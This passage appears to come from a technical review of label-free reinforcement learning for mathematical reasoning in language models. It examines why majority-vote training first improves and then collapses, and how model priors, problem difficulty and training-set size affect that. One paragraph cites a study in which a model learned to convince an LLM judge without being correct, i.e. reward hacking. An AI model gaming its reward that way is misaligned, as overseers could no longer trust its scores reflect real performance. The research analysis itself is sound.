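Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned one lasted longest before failing, but among the Qwen models, instruction tuning did no better than no tuning. More training before reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself delay failure. Extra mathematics training helped in both families, though it only delayed failure in Llama.

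These pairs also differ in more than their priors. DeepSeek built its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not the plain Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the most striking contrast combines the effects of extra mathematics pre-training and fine-tuning. Llama's collapse by step 40 may partly reflect trouble with answer formatting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used instruction-tuned Llama models for its main experiments because the base versions did not reliably write answers in the required format. A model that often fails to produce a readable answer gives the vote few answers to count, whatever it knows about mathematics.

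A reward accuracy above 0.8 is also weak evidence of a good prior, because scattered answers can keep it high even when most votes are wrong. The distilled model's answers clearly did not converge.

Contamination is another possibility. If a model saw benchmark problems and their answers during pre-training, it will be confident and correct on them, and label-free training can bring those answers out without improving its reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lists contamination among the known sources of apparent gains, and He and colleagues cite it as a reason for comparing model families. Their comparison can't distinguish contamination from a good prior, because the two look the same on contaminated problems.

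### Bigger models did not last longer

He et al. found that smaller models outlasted larger ones from the same family, so greater strength alone does not make a model last longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable significantly longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematics pre-training, lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. They suggest that larger models have more capacity to fit noisy rewards and so reach a degenerate solution sooner.

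This is consistent with the claim about priors, because a larger model can be right more often and still be just as confident in its wrong answers. But it does rule out using general ability as a stand-in for the prior. Another possible explanation is that the larger model goes through its rise and fall in fewer steps, since the same number of steps at the same settings need not move a small model and a large one equally far along the same path.

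Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did better. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, majority-vote training took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent, the 3-billion-parameter version from 53.6 to 46.0, and the 7-billion-parameter version from 72.4 to 76.1. They measured accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget, while He and colleagues measured how long each model lasted, and the two studies trained on different problems. Still, the larger model did better in one study and worse in the other, so size has no consistent effect that could support a theory of the prior.

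The smallest model's fall to 10.9 per cent also shows that considering the prior one problem at a time doesn't fully explain the effect of training. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 10.9 per cent is close to guessing. A model that averaged 39.5 per cent before training almost certainly had the right majority answer on far more than a tenth of the questions, and sharpening alone would have preserved those answers. Training must therefore have changed many majority answers from right to wrong.

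### When nearly every majority is wrong

The clearest example of a bad prior, again from Wang and colleagues, is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. Before label-free training, the model solved 0.8 per cent of attempts at the 30 competition problems, or about 8 in 960. During training, the average share of the winning answer rose steadily to nearly 100 per cent, but the accuracy of the majority answers stayed near zero, and the model's own accuracy eventually fell to zero. All four label-free methods they tried on this model and benchmark collapsed.

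The sharpening theorem is enough to explain this run. The model's majority answer was wrong on almost every problem at the start, and training made the model certain of those answers. This explanation doesn't require errors to spread between problems. Accuracy fell only slightly because it started below one percent. Agreement rose to its maximum even though almost none of the model's answers were correct at any stage, so a rising reward is not evidence that the model had anything worth sharpening.

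It also tested the model only on the training problems. He and colleagues showed in their single-problem runs that a model can reinforce wrong answers on its training problems and still improve on others.

### Models that fail from the start

Some models never reach a peak because they get worse immediately. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested five rewards based on the model's uncertainty, the length of its solutions, or both, but no majority-vote reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct degraded from the beginning under all five. One reward, which encouraged longer solutions, made every model collapse. Under the other four, two Qwen3 models improved at first, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, improved briefly and then collapsed quickly.

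They read this as a ladder of reasoning ability, with Llama at the bottom and Qwen3 at the top. The scores allow other readings.

| Model | Before training | Best label-free result | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9% | no improvement | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |

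Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points even with correct answers, so it was hard to improve with any reward in this set-up. The other three models started within three points of each other and gained 0.8, 10 and 22 points. Much of that difference may come from a limit on length, which weakens the evidence that something other than average accuracy matters. The researchers capped solutions at 4,000 tokens and ran Qwen3 in its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning. When they doubled the cap, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 91.9 per cent of MATH-500 problems within five attempts, up from 80.5 per cent. A reward for brevity teaches such a model to finish within the cap, and Zhang, Cheng and Chu suspect that this is why their pure length penalty did best under the shorter cap.

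Contamination is a less likely explanation for Qwen3's gains here. The length penalty raised Qwen3-8B from 9.2 to 36.7 per cent on AIME 2026, which was held after every model in the study was released. But the gain could still come from learning to finish within the limit, which would help as much on new problems as on old ones.

### The dispute over initial entropy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, offer a rival account based on entropy instead of correctness. They propose that within a model family, label-free training works on models that start with high entropy and fails on those that start with low entropy. They trained on 7,500 problems with three rewards for confidence, and left majority voting for later work. Accuracy generally rose for fewer than 20 steps of 128 problems each, about a third of a pass through the data, and then declined. A mathematics-specialised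 Qwen model was the exception and kept improving.

One explanation is that the base model is underconfident. Its responses are hesitant and long, and some contain no final answer. Training reduces its use of words such as "but" and "wait", which improves accuracy until the model becomes overconfident and no longer checks its reasoning.

One experiment varied entropy within a model family by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then training each blend with the self-certainty reward. Blends with up to 15 per cent of the instruction-tuned model had initial entropies from 0.828 down to 0.489 and improved substantially. The 20 per cent blend, with an initial entropy of 0.436, and the pure instruction-tuned model, at 0.377, improved little or not at all.

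This is a better-controlled comparison than one between families, but the blending changes more than entropy. The instruction-tuned model already knows how to format an answer, and formatting turns out to be where the early gain came from. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B began with 67 wrongly formatted responses, of which 31 had the right answer. By step 20 only 3 were wrongly formatted. The number of correct answers in the correct format had risen from 260 to 288, yet the number of correct answers in any format had slipped from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was down to 261, going by the individual entries in their table. (Their text gives 235, apparently because the totals for right and wrong answers were swapped.)

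So for this model, accuracy peaked when the easy formatting gains ran out and a real decline in correct answers began to show. High initial entropy may predict improvement mainly because it comes with bad formatting. The explanation based on hesitation words is even weaker. In Qwen3-4B, these words were as frequent at step 80 as at step 20, so their frequency can't explain any decline between those steps.

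He et al. reply that entropy results from sharpening and does not determine its outcome. In both of their main pairs, the base model started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned one but had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner. If high entropy protected reasoning, they argue, the base models should have done better.

The reply is a good objection to the idea that high entropy is generally good for a model, but a weaker one to *No Free Lunch*. That paper is about whether a model improves at first, and the reply is about how long it can train before it collapses. A badly formatted, uncertain model could both have more to gain early and collapse sooner. Initial entropy also can't be a consequence of training, because it is measured before training starts. If anything, the comparison by He and colleagues suggests that initial entropy might predict early collapse, though two pairs of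 models that differ in so many other ways can't establish that.

Ding tested the effect of entropy more directly, in a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Raising the temperature at which a network samples its answers makes it less confident without changing which answer it prefers, so label accuracy under a large vote stays fixed while entropy rises. A larger share of runs collapsed with each increase in temperature. Ding's explanation is that a shared push can more easily change the answer on undecided problems. Yet 17 of 42 runs of the most confident version of the standard network also collapsed, even though it had almost no undecided problems.

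In language models, He and colleagues found that a higher temperature delayed collapse. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 kept label accuracy stable for longer but reduced its peak. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 or 0.6 made the model settle too early on answers that could be wrong. Ding counted how many runs collapsed, while He and colleagues looked at when they collapsed, so the two findings are compatible if extra randomness delays collapse but makes it more likely. Entropy affects training, but it doesn't indicate whether the model's preferred answers are right.

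### Changing the prior within one family

Rahman and colleagues come closest to changing what a model knows while keeping its architecture the same. They continued pre-training Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned both the original and the continued version on the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions as the target. Finally, they applied majority-vote training to each of the four resulting models.

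The gains depended on fine-tuning on reasoning traces. With traces, the original model improved modestly and the continued version improved the most. Without them, neither improved substantially, even though the continued version had trained on 52 billion extra tokens of mathematics. The standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B stayed flat or got worse. The traces also made the training reward take longer to level off. This is direct evidence that a model's earlier training can change the timing within a family, although the reward levelling off is not the same event as accuracy peaking.

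Rahman and colleagues attribute the effect to faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer, as judged by another language model. Llama's solutions were more diverse than Qwen's but less faithful, and Llama reached the maximum reward sooner but generalised worse. This is further evidence against theories that treat varied output as a good sign. The measurements come from training on eight problems with an answer key, so they are only indirect evidence about majority voting.

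In their comparison of existing models, each model trained only on problems it had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, drawn evenly across levels of difficulty. This control should have given the models similar average accuracy on their own training sets, yet under majority voting only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science problems and collapsed after 500 steps.

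Neither experiment isolates the match between confidence and correctness, because fine-tuning on traces also changes accuracy, formatting and solution length. And the researchers kept only traces with correct final answers, so answer keys had shaped the model before label-free training began.

### Prior or settings?

The evidence suggests that the base model influences which runs fail first, but that training settings strongly affect when they fail. It does not support the stronger claim that the prior, and not engineering, sets the timing. He and colleagues moved the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from within 20 steps to beyond a full pass through the data just by changing how they split each batch into updates. That shift is as large as most of the differences they saw between models. The order of collapse was more stable, and the ranking of seven models by how long they lasted stayed roughly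 the same across several settings.

The argument is also somewhat circular. He et al. propose measuring the prior by how many steps a model lasts before it collapses, so a better prior means a later collapse by definition. An independent test would compute the gap Δ before training and check whether it predicts the peak step. Their comparison instead groups models by training stage, size and generation, and infers the prior from how training went.

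Even a perfect measurement on one set of problems might not apply to another. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed flat or got worse for Rahman and colleagues, but it rose from 40.3 to 57.4 per cent on MATH-500 when Wang and colleagues applied majority-vote training directly to those questions. On AIME 2025, where the model began at 0.3 per cent, the same method made it collapse.

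## How hard the training problems are for the model

The same model can improve on one set of problems and collapse on another, so the choice of problems must affect when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues propose that models collapse sooner on harder problems. Their runs support this, but the problem sets they compared differ in more than difficulty, and one run that looks stable was too short to show a decline.

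### Two measures of difficulty

Human difficulty ratings can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a particular model. Zuo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, whose problems are rated from 1 (easiest) to 5. Before training, the model's accuracy was 25.9 per cent at level 1, 36.3 per cent at level 3 and 22.3 per cent at level 5, so the problems rated easiest were almost as hard for it as those rated hardest. Its level-1 responses averaged 2,339 tokens before label-free training and 624 after, so it probably failed many of these problems because it rambled, not because the mathematics was too hard.

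Researchers can instead measure difficulty from the model's own attempts. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that are correct, so computing it requires an answer key. The majority frequency is the share that give the most common answer, which requires no key. Suppose a model attempts each of three problems 32 times:

| Problem | Most common answer | Correct attempts | Majority frequency | Pass rate |
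|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right, 28 attempts | 28 | 88% | 88% |
| B | Wrong, 28 attempts | 2 | 88% | 6% |
| C | Wrong, 4 attempts | 2 | 13% | 6% |

When the majority answer is right, pass rate and majority frequency are equal because they count the same attempts. They differ most when the model gives the same wrong answer on most attempts, as on problem B, which is one of the hardest problems by pass rate and one of the easiest by majority frequency.

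B and C have the same pass rate but affect training differently. On B, the vote rewards 28 wrong solutions, and only 6 per cent of the rewards match what an answer key would give. On C, the wrong answers are scattered and 81 per cent of the rewards match, which is the "lucky hit" effect. This effect lasted throughout training in Zuo and colleagues' run on AIME 2024, where label accuracy rarely exceeded 50 per cent but reward accuracy never fell below 75 per cent.

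Majority frequency is a useful substitute for the pass rate only if problems like B are rare. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, drew 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B. Frequent answers were mostly right, rare answers were mostly wrong, and answers of intermediate frequency could be either. On a benchmark where the model is nearly always wrong, high agreement would be much weaker evidence that a problem is easy. Majority frequency also has to be measured before label-free training, because that training raises agreement on right and wrong answers alike.

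### Three training sets

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: the DAPO collection, 12,000 generally easier problems from the MATH dataset (MATH-12K), and 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. The table assumes their default of 16 problems per step.

| Training set | Problems | Steps per pass | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 17,398 | about 1,087 | Accuracy peaks at 400 to 600 steps |
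| MATH-12K | 12,000 | 750 | Collapse only after more than two passes, or 1,500 steps |
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | about 57 | No collapse in ten passes, or about 575 steps |

The comparison between DAPO and MATH-12K is good evidence that the kind of problem matters. By step 600, accuracy was already past its peak on DAPO, but it held up for at least another 900 steps on MATH-12K. The size of the sets can't explain this difference. At step 600 the model had seen 9,600 problems in each run and had not finished its first pass through either set, so the number of problems left had made no difference yet.

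Difficulty is the most likely reason, but the form of the answers may also matter. DAPO answers are all integers, while MATH answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, which may make it harder for a model trained on MATH to end up giving the same answer to every problem.

The AIME run could help separate difficulty from size, because its problems are hard but few. Over ten passes, label-free training matched or outperformed answer-key training. But those ten passes took only about 575 steps, and accuracy on DAPO peaked at 400 to 600 steps. If the AIME problems affected the model the same way, its accuracy would barely have started to fall by the end of the run. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base remained stable on MATH-12K and collapsed on DAPO, but its results on the AIME problems were mixed. So these runs don't show that a small set of hard problems is safe.

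He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on four training sets, with one pass through each. On the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, the reward rose while accuracy fell. On the two smaller ones, with about 8,000 and 17,000, accuracy was still steady or rising at the end. They attribute this difference to size, but one pass through a larger set also takes more steps. At their default of 64 problems per step, the runs lasted roughly 125, 270, 625 and 875 steps, from the smallest set to the largest. Accuracy might also have fallen on the smaller sets if training had continued. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty either.

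### Training on the easiest third

Shafayat and colleagues tested their idea more directly by selecting easy problems from within DAPO. They drew 32 solutions to each problem from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ranked the problems separately by pass rate and majority frequency, and kept the easiest third of each ranking, about 5,800 problems. They then trained the model on each subset for three passes, which takes about as many steps as one pass through the full set.

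Accuracy didn't collapse on either subset, although these runs lasted about twice as long as the full-set run took to peak. It also reached roughly the level of answer-key training on all of DAPO, whereas label-free training on the full set peaked at three quarters of that level. Filtering therefore raised the best accuracy and postponed the decline, but it is unknown for how long, because the runs ended before accuracy declined.

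Qwen3-14B-Base didn't collapse on these problems either. Its subsets were chosen using the 7-billion-parameter model's attempts, so they contained problems that the smaller model found easy. That suggests the difficulty ranking doesn't have to be exact.

### Why easy problems might delay the peak

The subset's smaller size is one possible explanation, and a random third of DAPO would have been a useful control. But 5,800 problems is still a large set. The full-set run had seen 6,400 to 9,600 distinct problems when it peaked, and the low end of that range is only slightly more than the subset contains. He and colleagues saw accuracy collapse on sets as small as 512 problems.

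Another possible explanation is that training on the easy subset nearly stops. On the subset chosen by pass rate, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1 and settled at around 0.9, which Shafayat and colleagues suggest leaves the model little to learn from. With their algorithm, the average size of the advantages on a problem is proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the majority frequency. This product is 0.25 when half the solutions agree and 0.09 when 90 per cent do, so at an average reward of 0.9 the average advantage was at most 36 per cent of its maximum size. It was smaller still if the model's solutions were unanimous on some problems and divided on others. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would keep their average size at up to 60 per cent of the maximum, so the same filter might delay the peak less under GRPO.

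The model also stayed fairly close to the base model, with a KL divergence slightly higher than under answer-key training but much lower than in the label-free run on the full set. If slower training is the whole explanation, a longer run would eventually peak and decline too, and Shafayat and colleagues accept that this could happen. But slower training would not explain the higher accuracy.

Easy problems also have fewer wrong majorities, at least when problems are selected by pass rate. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong majorities cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on DAPO. Under ordinary majority voting, accuracy rose and then fell rapidly, and label accuracy declined steadily before the sharp drop. When they used the answer key to remove every problem with a wrong majority,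 training was stable.

This experiment shows that collapse depends on wrong votes, but not how many it takes to cause it. Leaving out all the wrong votes amounts to training with an answer key on the problems where the majority is right. It also removes any problem whose majority answer changes from right to wrong during training, which a filter applied once at the start can't do. Wang and colleagues report that, after label-free training on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct failed to find some of the solutions that its majority vote had found before training. They attribute this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

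Ding's explanation depends on the model's confidence, not on whether its answers are correct. Suppose there are two possible answers, + and −, and the model favours + on half the problems and − on the other half. A change in the shared parameters then makes + slightly more likely on all of them. In the simplest case, with three samples per vote, the pull towards a problem's majority answer grows with that answer's probability up to about 79 per cent, then weakens. Below 79 per cent, the change therefore strengthens the pull towards + on the first half and weakens the pull towards − on the second, so the shift towards + grows. Above 79 per cent, both effects reverse and counteract the shift.

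In Ding's simulations, raising the majority answer's starting probability from 54 to 75 per cent increased the number of problems needed for a collapse from 189 to 8,740. By this account, even problems that the model answers confidently but wrongly help to stabilise the others. The evidence is weaker for real networks, since some of Ding's small Transformers collapsed even though they started confident on almost every problem.

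These explanations imply different measures. If wrong votes are the cause, problems like B are harmful and the pass rate is the better filter. If training merely slows down, or a shared push has less effect on problems where the model is confident, agreement is the better filter. Shafayat and colleagues got similar results with both measures, but this can settle the question only if their two subsets contained very different numbers of problems that the model got confidently wrong.

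### Harder problems also teach less

Difficulty plays a different role in Zuo and colleagues' analysis of when label-free training fails, which focuses on models learning too little rather than learning and then declining. They blame a lack of prior knowledge and unsuitable settings. In two failed runs on AIME 2024, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high throughout training. The model never settled on its answers, which is the opposite of a collapse. They recommend more passes through the data for small, hard datasets, and used 80 for AIME 2024 and 10 for MATH-500.

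To test the effect of difficulty, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each level of MATH-500.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 71.2% | 45.4 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 43.2 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 40.0 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 26.2 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 39.2% | 16.8 |

The accuracy gain from training shrinks with each step up in difficulty, even though accuracy before training was similar at levels 1 and 5. The paper concludes that the model knows too little to learn from the harder problems. Some of the difference probably comes from learning to finish an answer, which is enough to solve an easy problem but not a hard one. Average response length fell by 73 per cent at level 1 and 44 per cent at level 5. The experiment measures the gain at each level but not when accuracy peaked, so it neither supports nor contradicts the idea that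 hard problems make accuracy peak earlier.

Average accuracy can also hide what happens to individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified the outcome of majority-vote training for every problem in MATH-500. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 53.8 per cent of the problems counted as degraded and 0.2 per cent as learned, while overall accuracy seemed stable or rose slightly. For Qwen3-4B, only 0.8 per cent were degraded. However, Zuo and colleagues report that the same Llama model rose from 43.9 to 61.6 per cent on this benchmark, so the share of degraded problems must depend on the training settings or on how degradation is defined.

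### Filtering and ordering by agreement

The easy-third experiment suggests a practical method that needs no answer key, which is to measure agreement before training and discard the problems where it is low. Most related work from 2026 takes other approaches. Hwang and colleagues list six recent remedies for wrong majorities, all of which change the votes, the rewards or the choice of solutions rather than the choice of problems.

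Yu and colleagues, for example, keep every problem but train only on solutions with the majority answer or the rarest answers. By itself, this filter changed average accuracy on three benchmarks from 45.9 to 46.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 40.3 to 40.0 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 35.3 to 38.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the peak moved. *Dual Consensus* (2026) also uses agreement, averaged over recent steps, to select solutions.

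*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) comes closer to filtering problems. Its method rewards a majority answer only if the votes are concentrated on it and it has a clear lead over the alternatives. Otherwise, the model learns only from answers that the method labels as wrong. The paper reasons, as Yu and colleagues do, that GRPO gives very large advantages to the winning solutions when agreement is low. An answer with 10 per cent of the votes earns an advantage of 3 per solution, against 0.33 for an answer with 90 per cent. But the answer with 10 per cent has only a ninth as many solutions, so the total push towards the winning answer is the same in both cases, although low agreement is still a good reason to distrust a vote.

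Wang, Lu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that measuring agreement among a model's answers can fail to identify the most harmful problems. They used correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems and majority votes for the rest, and compared ways of choosing that 20 per cent. Choosing by the spread of the model's answers, or by the average probability of its solutions, didn't prevent collapse. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 31.5 and 32.7 per cent with these two methods, 32.2 per cent with random choice and 32.0 per cent with no correct answers. They say they aim to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from during training). If these scores are from the best checkpoint, neither method raised the peak much.

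A better criterion was the distance between the advantages from the vote and those from the answer key:

$$s = \lVert A^{\text{key}} - A^{\text{vote}} \rVert_2$$

If five of eight solutions share a wrong answer and the other three are correct, s is 5.66. If the other three are also wrong, s is only 2.83, because the answer key would give every solution an advantage of zero. By this measure, the most harmful problems are ones the model can sometimes solve. Choosing training problems by s largely prevented collapse and raised accuracy to 35.0 per cent, but computing s requires the correct answers.

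They therefore trained a classifier on the answers they had already obtained, to predict which votes were reliable and which errors were most harmful. Their method keeps the votes predicted to be reliable, obtains answers for the problems with the largest predicted s, and drops the rest. Training was stable and accuracy reached 37.1 per cent, against 41.1 per cent with a full answer key. Selecting problems can therefore prevent collapse within two passes through DAPO, at least when some correct answers guide the selection.

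Another option is to train first on the problems where the model is already confident, which Ding suggests but has not tested. Some systems that generate their own training problems do the opposite. *TTSR* (2026) favours problems on which the model's votes split, and He and colleagues describe a system called R-Zero that aims for about 50 per cent confidence. Such problems produce the strongest updates, because m(1 − m) is largest when the votes split evenly. In Ding's model, a shared push also grows fastest on these problems.

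## How many problems the model trains on

In label-free reinforcement learning, a large training set seems to be riskier than a small one. The opposite is true in ordinary machine learning, where a model may memorise a small training set and learn nothing that carries over to new cases. With label-free training, a model that trains hundreds of times on the same few dozen problems can keep its accuracy, while the same model collapses when it trains on thousands. The best evidence for this is one experiment by He and colleagues on one small model, and Ding has since proposed a theory of why it happens.

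### The dataset-size sweep

He et al. drew random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each with the majority-vote reward. Every run took 600 steps of 32 problems, so each model trained on 19,200 problems, counting repeats, and only the number of distinct problems varied.

| Problems in the set | Passes in 600 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
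| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The three smallest training-set sizes were each run with three random seeds. Training on 32 problems never led to collapse and training on 512 always did, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1 while the share of correct answers stayed high.

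The threshold lies between 128 and 512 problems for this model and these settings, and is probably different for others. The 7-billion-parameter model of Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 AIME problems for about 575 steps without collapsing. We also can't tell from the sweep what happens with the small sets after step 600.

The comparison of four whole datasets is weaker evidence than the sweep because the larger datasets got more training steps as well as more problems. In the sweep, sets of 8,192 and 16,384 problems led to collapse within 600 steps. The runs on the two whole datasets of similar size lasted only about 125 and 270 steps, so they probably ended before they could collapse.

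### Training on wrong majorities

A small set might be safe only because most of the model's majority answers to it happen to be right. To test this, He and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each DAPO problem from the untrained model and chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40 per cent of the votes. They trained on these problems as before, with eight solutions per vote.

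In a few early steps, the vote was right by chance on one or two of the 32 problems. After about 100 steps, it was wrong on all of them, and the model's solutions were converging on the wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

This run was heading for collapse by the reward-accuracy measure that He and colleagues use elsewhere. Reward accuracy on the training problems can therefore fall to its lowest level while held-out accuracy is still above its starting value.

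The model may have improved without learning mathematics from wrong answers. Some Qwen models improve a lot with very little data. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight problems with an answer key, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 32 points before the training reward levelled off. At the same step, a run on 2,048 problems did no better on mathematics benchmarks. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also warns that Qwen models can benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness. A control run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show how much of the gain depended on the votes.

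*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives a reason to expect the opposite result. Errors that cancel across different problems may add up when training repeats the same problems, because the same wrong answer can win on a problem at every pass. This fits what happened on the 32 training problems, where every majority answer ended up wrong. For some reason the damage did not spread to other problems, or was too small to outweigh the gains there.

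### Test-time training

Benchmarks are small, so the obvious use for small-set training is test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and, in a separate run, on DAPO, using 40 problems per step in both. In the AMC run, the reward and the share of correct answers both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on. In the DAPO run, accuracy rose and then fell. They conclude that test-time training is a safe application of self-generated rewards.

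That conclusion is too strong. In test-time training, the goal is accuracy on the training problems themselves, and the experiment with wrong majorities shows that a small training set does not protect it. Wang and colleagues applied majority-vote training to five models on test sets of different sizes and measured accuracy on those same sets at the end of a fixed budget.

| Test set | Problems | Accuracy before training, lowest to highest | Improved | Declined or collapsed |
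|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 2.9–12.2% | 5 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.3–8.0% | 3 | 2 |
| AMC | 83 | 18.5–46.8% | 5 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 40.3–74.0% | 5 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 1,351 | 39.5–72.4% | 2 | 3 |

The largest set had the most failures, as we would expect if size mattered. But it is also the only multiple-choice set, so a model has just a few letters to converge on, regardless of the question. Size can't explain the failures on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. As noted earlier, both models started with almost no correct answers to reinforce on that set.

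*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found less dramatic results in the same situation. In 30 steps of test-time training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.8 to 62.1 per cent on MATH-500 but only from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent on SynLogic, a set of logic problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained nearly nine points on MATH-500 but stayed at 0.8 per cent on SynLogic. Thirty steps may be too few for a collapse to show, and it would hardly be visible with accuracy as low as it was on SynLogic.

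A model can start failing problems it used to solve even when its average accuracy improves. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found 31 times as many problems that got worse as problems the model newly learned to solve. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58 per cent of the time early in training, and almost never in the final third. These losses rarely reversed. Training on a small set of problems may prevent damage to the model as a whole, but the model can still settle on the wrong answer to any problem in the set.

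### Why a small set might be safer

Perhaps a small set stops providing gradient, since a problem with a unanimous vote no longer changes the model. In 600 passes over 32 problems, the model has time to reach near-unanimity on all of them, after which they provide little gradient. With 16,384 problems, it sees most of them only once, so nearly every batch still contains split votes.

Rahman and colleagues found something similar in eight-problem runs that used an answer key. After the training reward levelled off, the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models gained at most another 1.5 points on MATH-500, and the Llama model never regained the accuracy it had at that step. But a model that trains on 512 problems sees each one about 37 times, and its answers to them should eventually become unanimous too. This doesn't explain why its accuracy falls before that happens.

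He and colleagues instead favour the explanation that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. The model overfits to those problems without changing its general behaviour, whereas training on a large set requires changes throughout the network. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the base model reached 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

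This evidence is weak. The paper averages the divergence over each run's own training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model changed on other problems, which is what "local" refers to. The reported value of 0.057 is also hard to interpret. The paper's formula compares probabilities of whole solutions, and on that scale, raising one answer's share from 30 per cent to nearly 100 requires a divergence of at least ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2. A value as low as 0.057 alongside near-total agreement is probably an average per token, which could add up to a large change over a long solution. The change also can't be entirely local, because training on 32 problems improved accuracy on problems outside the set.

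With some imperfect rewards, training on fewer problems lowers accuracy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the reward came from another language model acting as a judge, and the model being trained could learn to convince the judge without being right. Using only a random 20 per cent of the training data made the training reward rise faster but resulted in lower accuracy on held-out problems. The paper describes this as faster reward hacking.

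Unlike with a judge, a model can earn the maximum majority-vote reward in two different ways. It can give the same response to every prompt, which Shafayat and colleagues point out is an optimal policy. It can also give a consistent answer to each problem, such as always 12 to one and always 7 to another. The second way takes longer the more problems there are, because the model has to settle on an answer to each one separately. Learning to answer 1 to everything takes no longer for 16,000 problems than for 32. Ding develops this comparison into a theory.

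### A race between two ways of agreeing

Suppose there are N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. Let z_i be the model's log-odds of answering + to problem i, so that zero means an even chance. Ding splits this number into two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter u_i affects only problem i. The parameter v is a shared direction that shifts the answers to all the problems at once, and λ measures how strongly each problem responds to it. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers, a particular format or a particular number.

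Each step trains on a batch drawn from the N problems. A given problem is in the batch only a fraction of the time, so u_i changes at a rate proportional to 1/N. But every problem in every batch acts on v. On average, the log-odds therefore change as

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where t counts steps, η is the step size, F is the average push that a vote gives to a single problem (the drift derived earlier for three samples per vote), and ⟨F⟩ is its average over all the problems. The first term sharpens each problem towards its own majority answer, and it gets weaker as N grows. The second term moves all the problems together, at a rate that doesn't depend on N.

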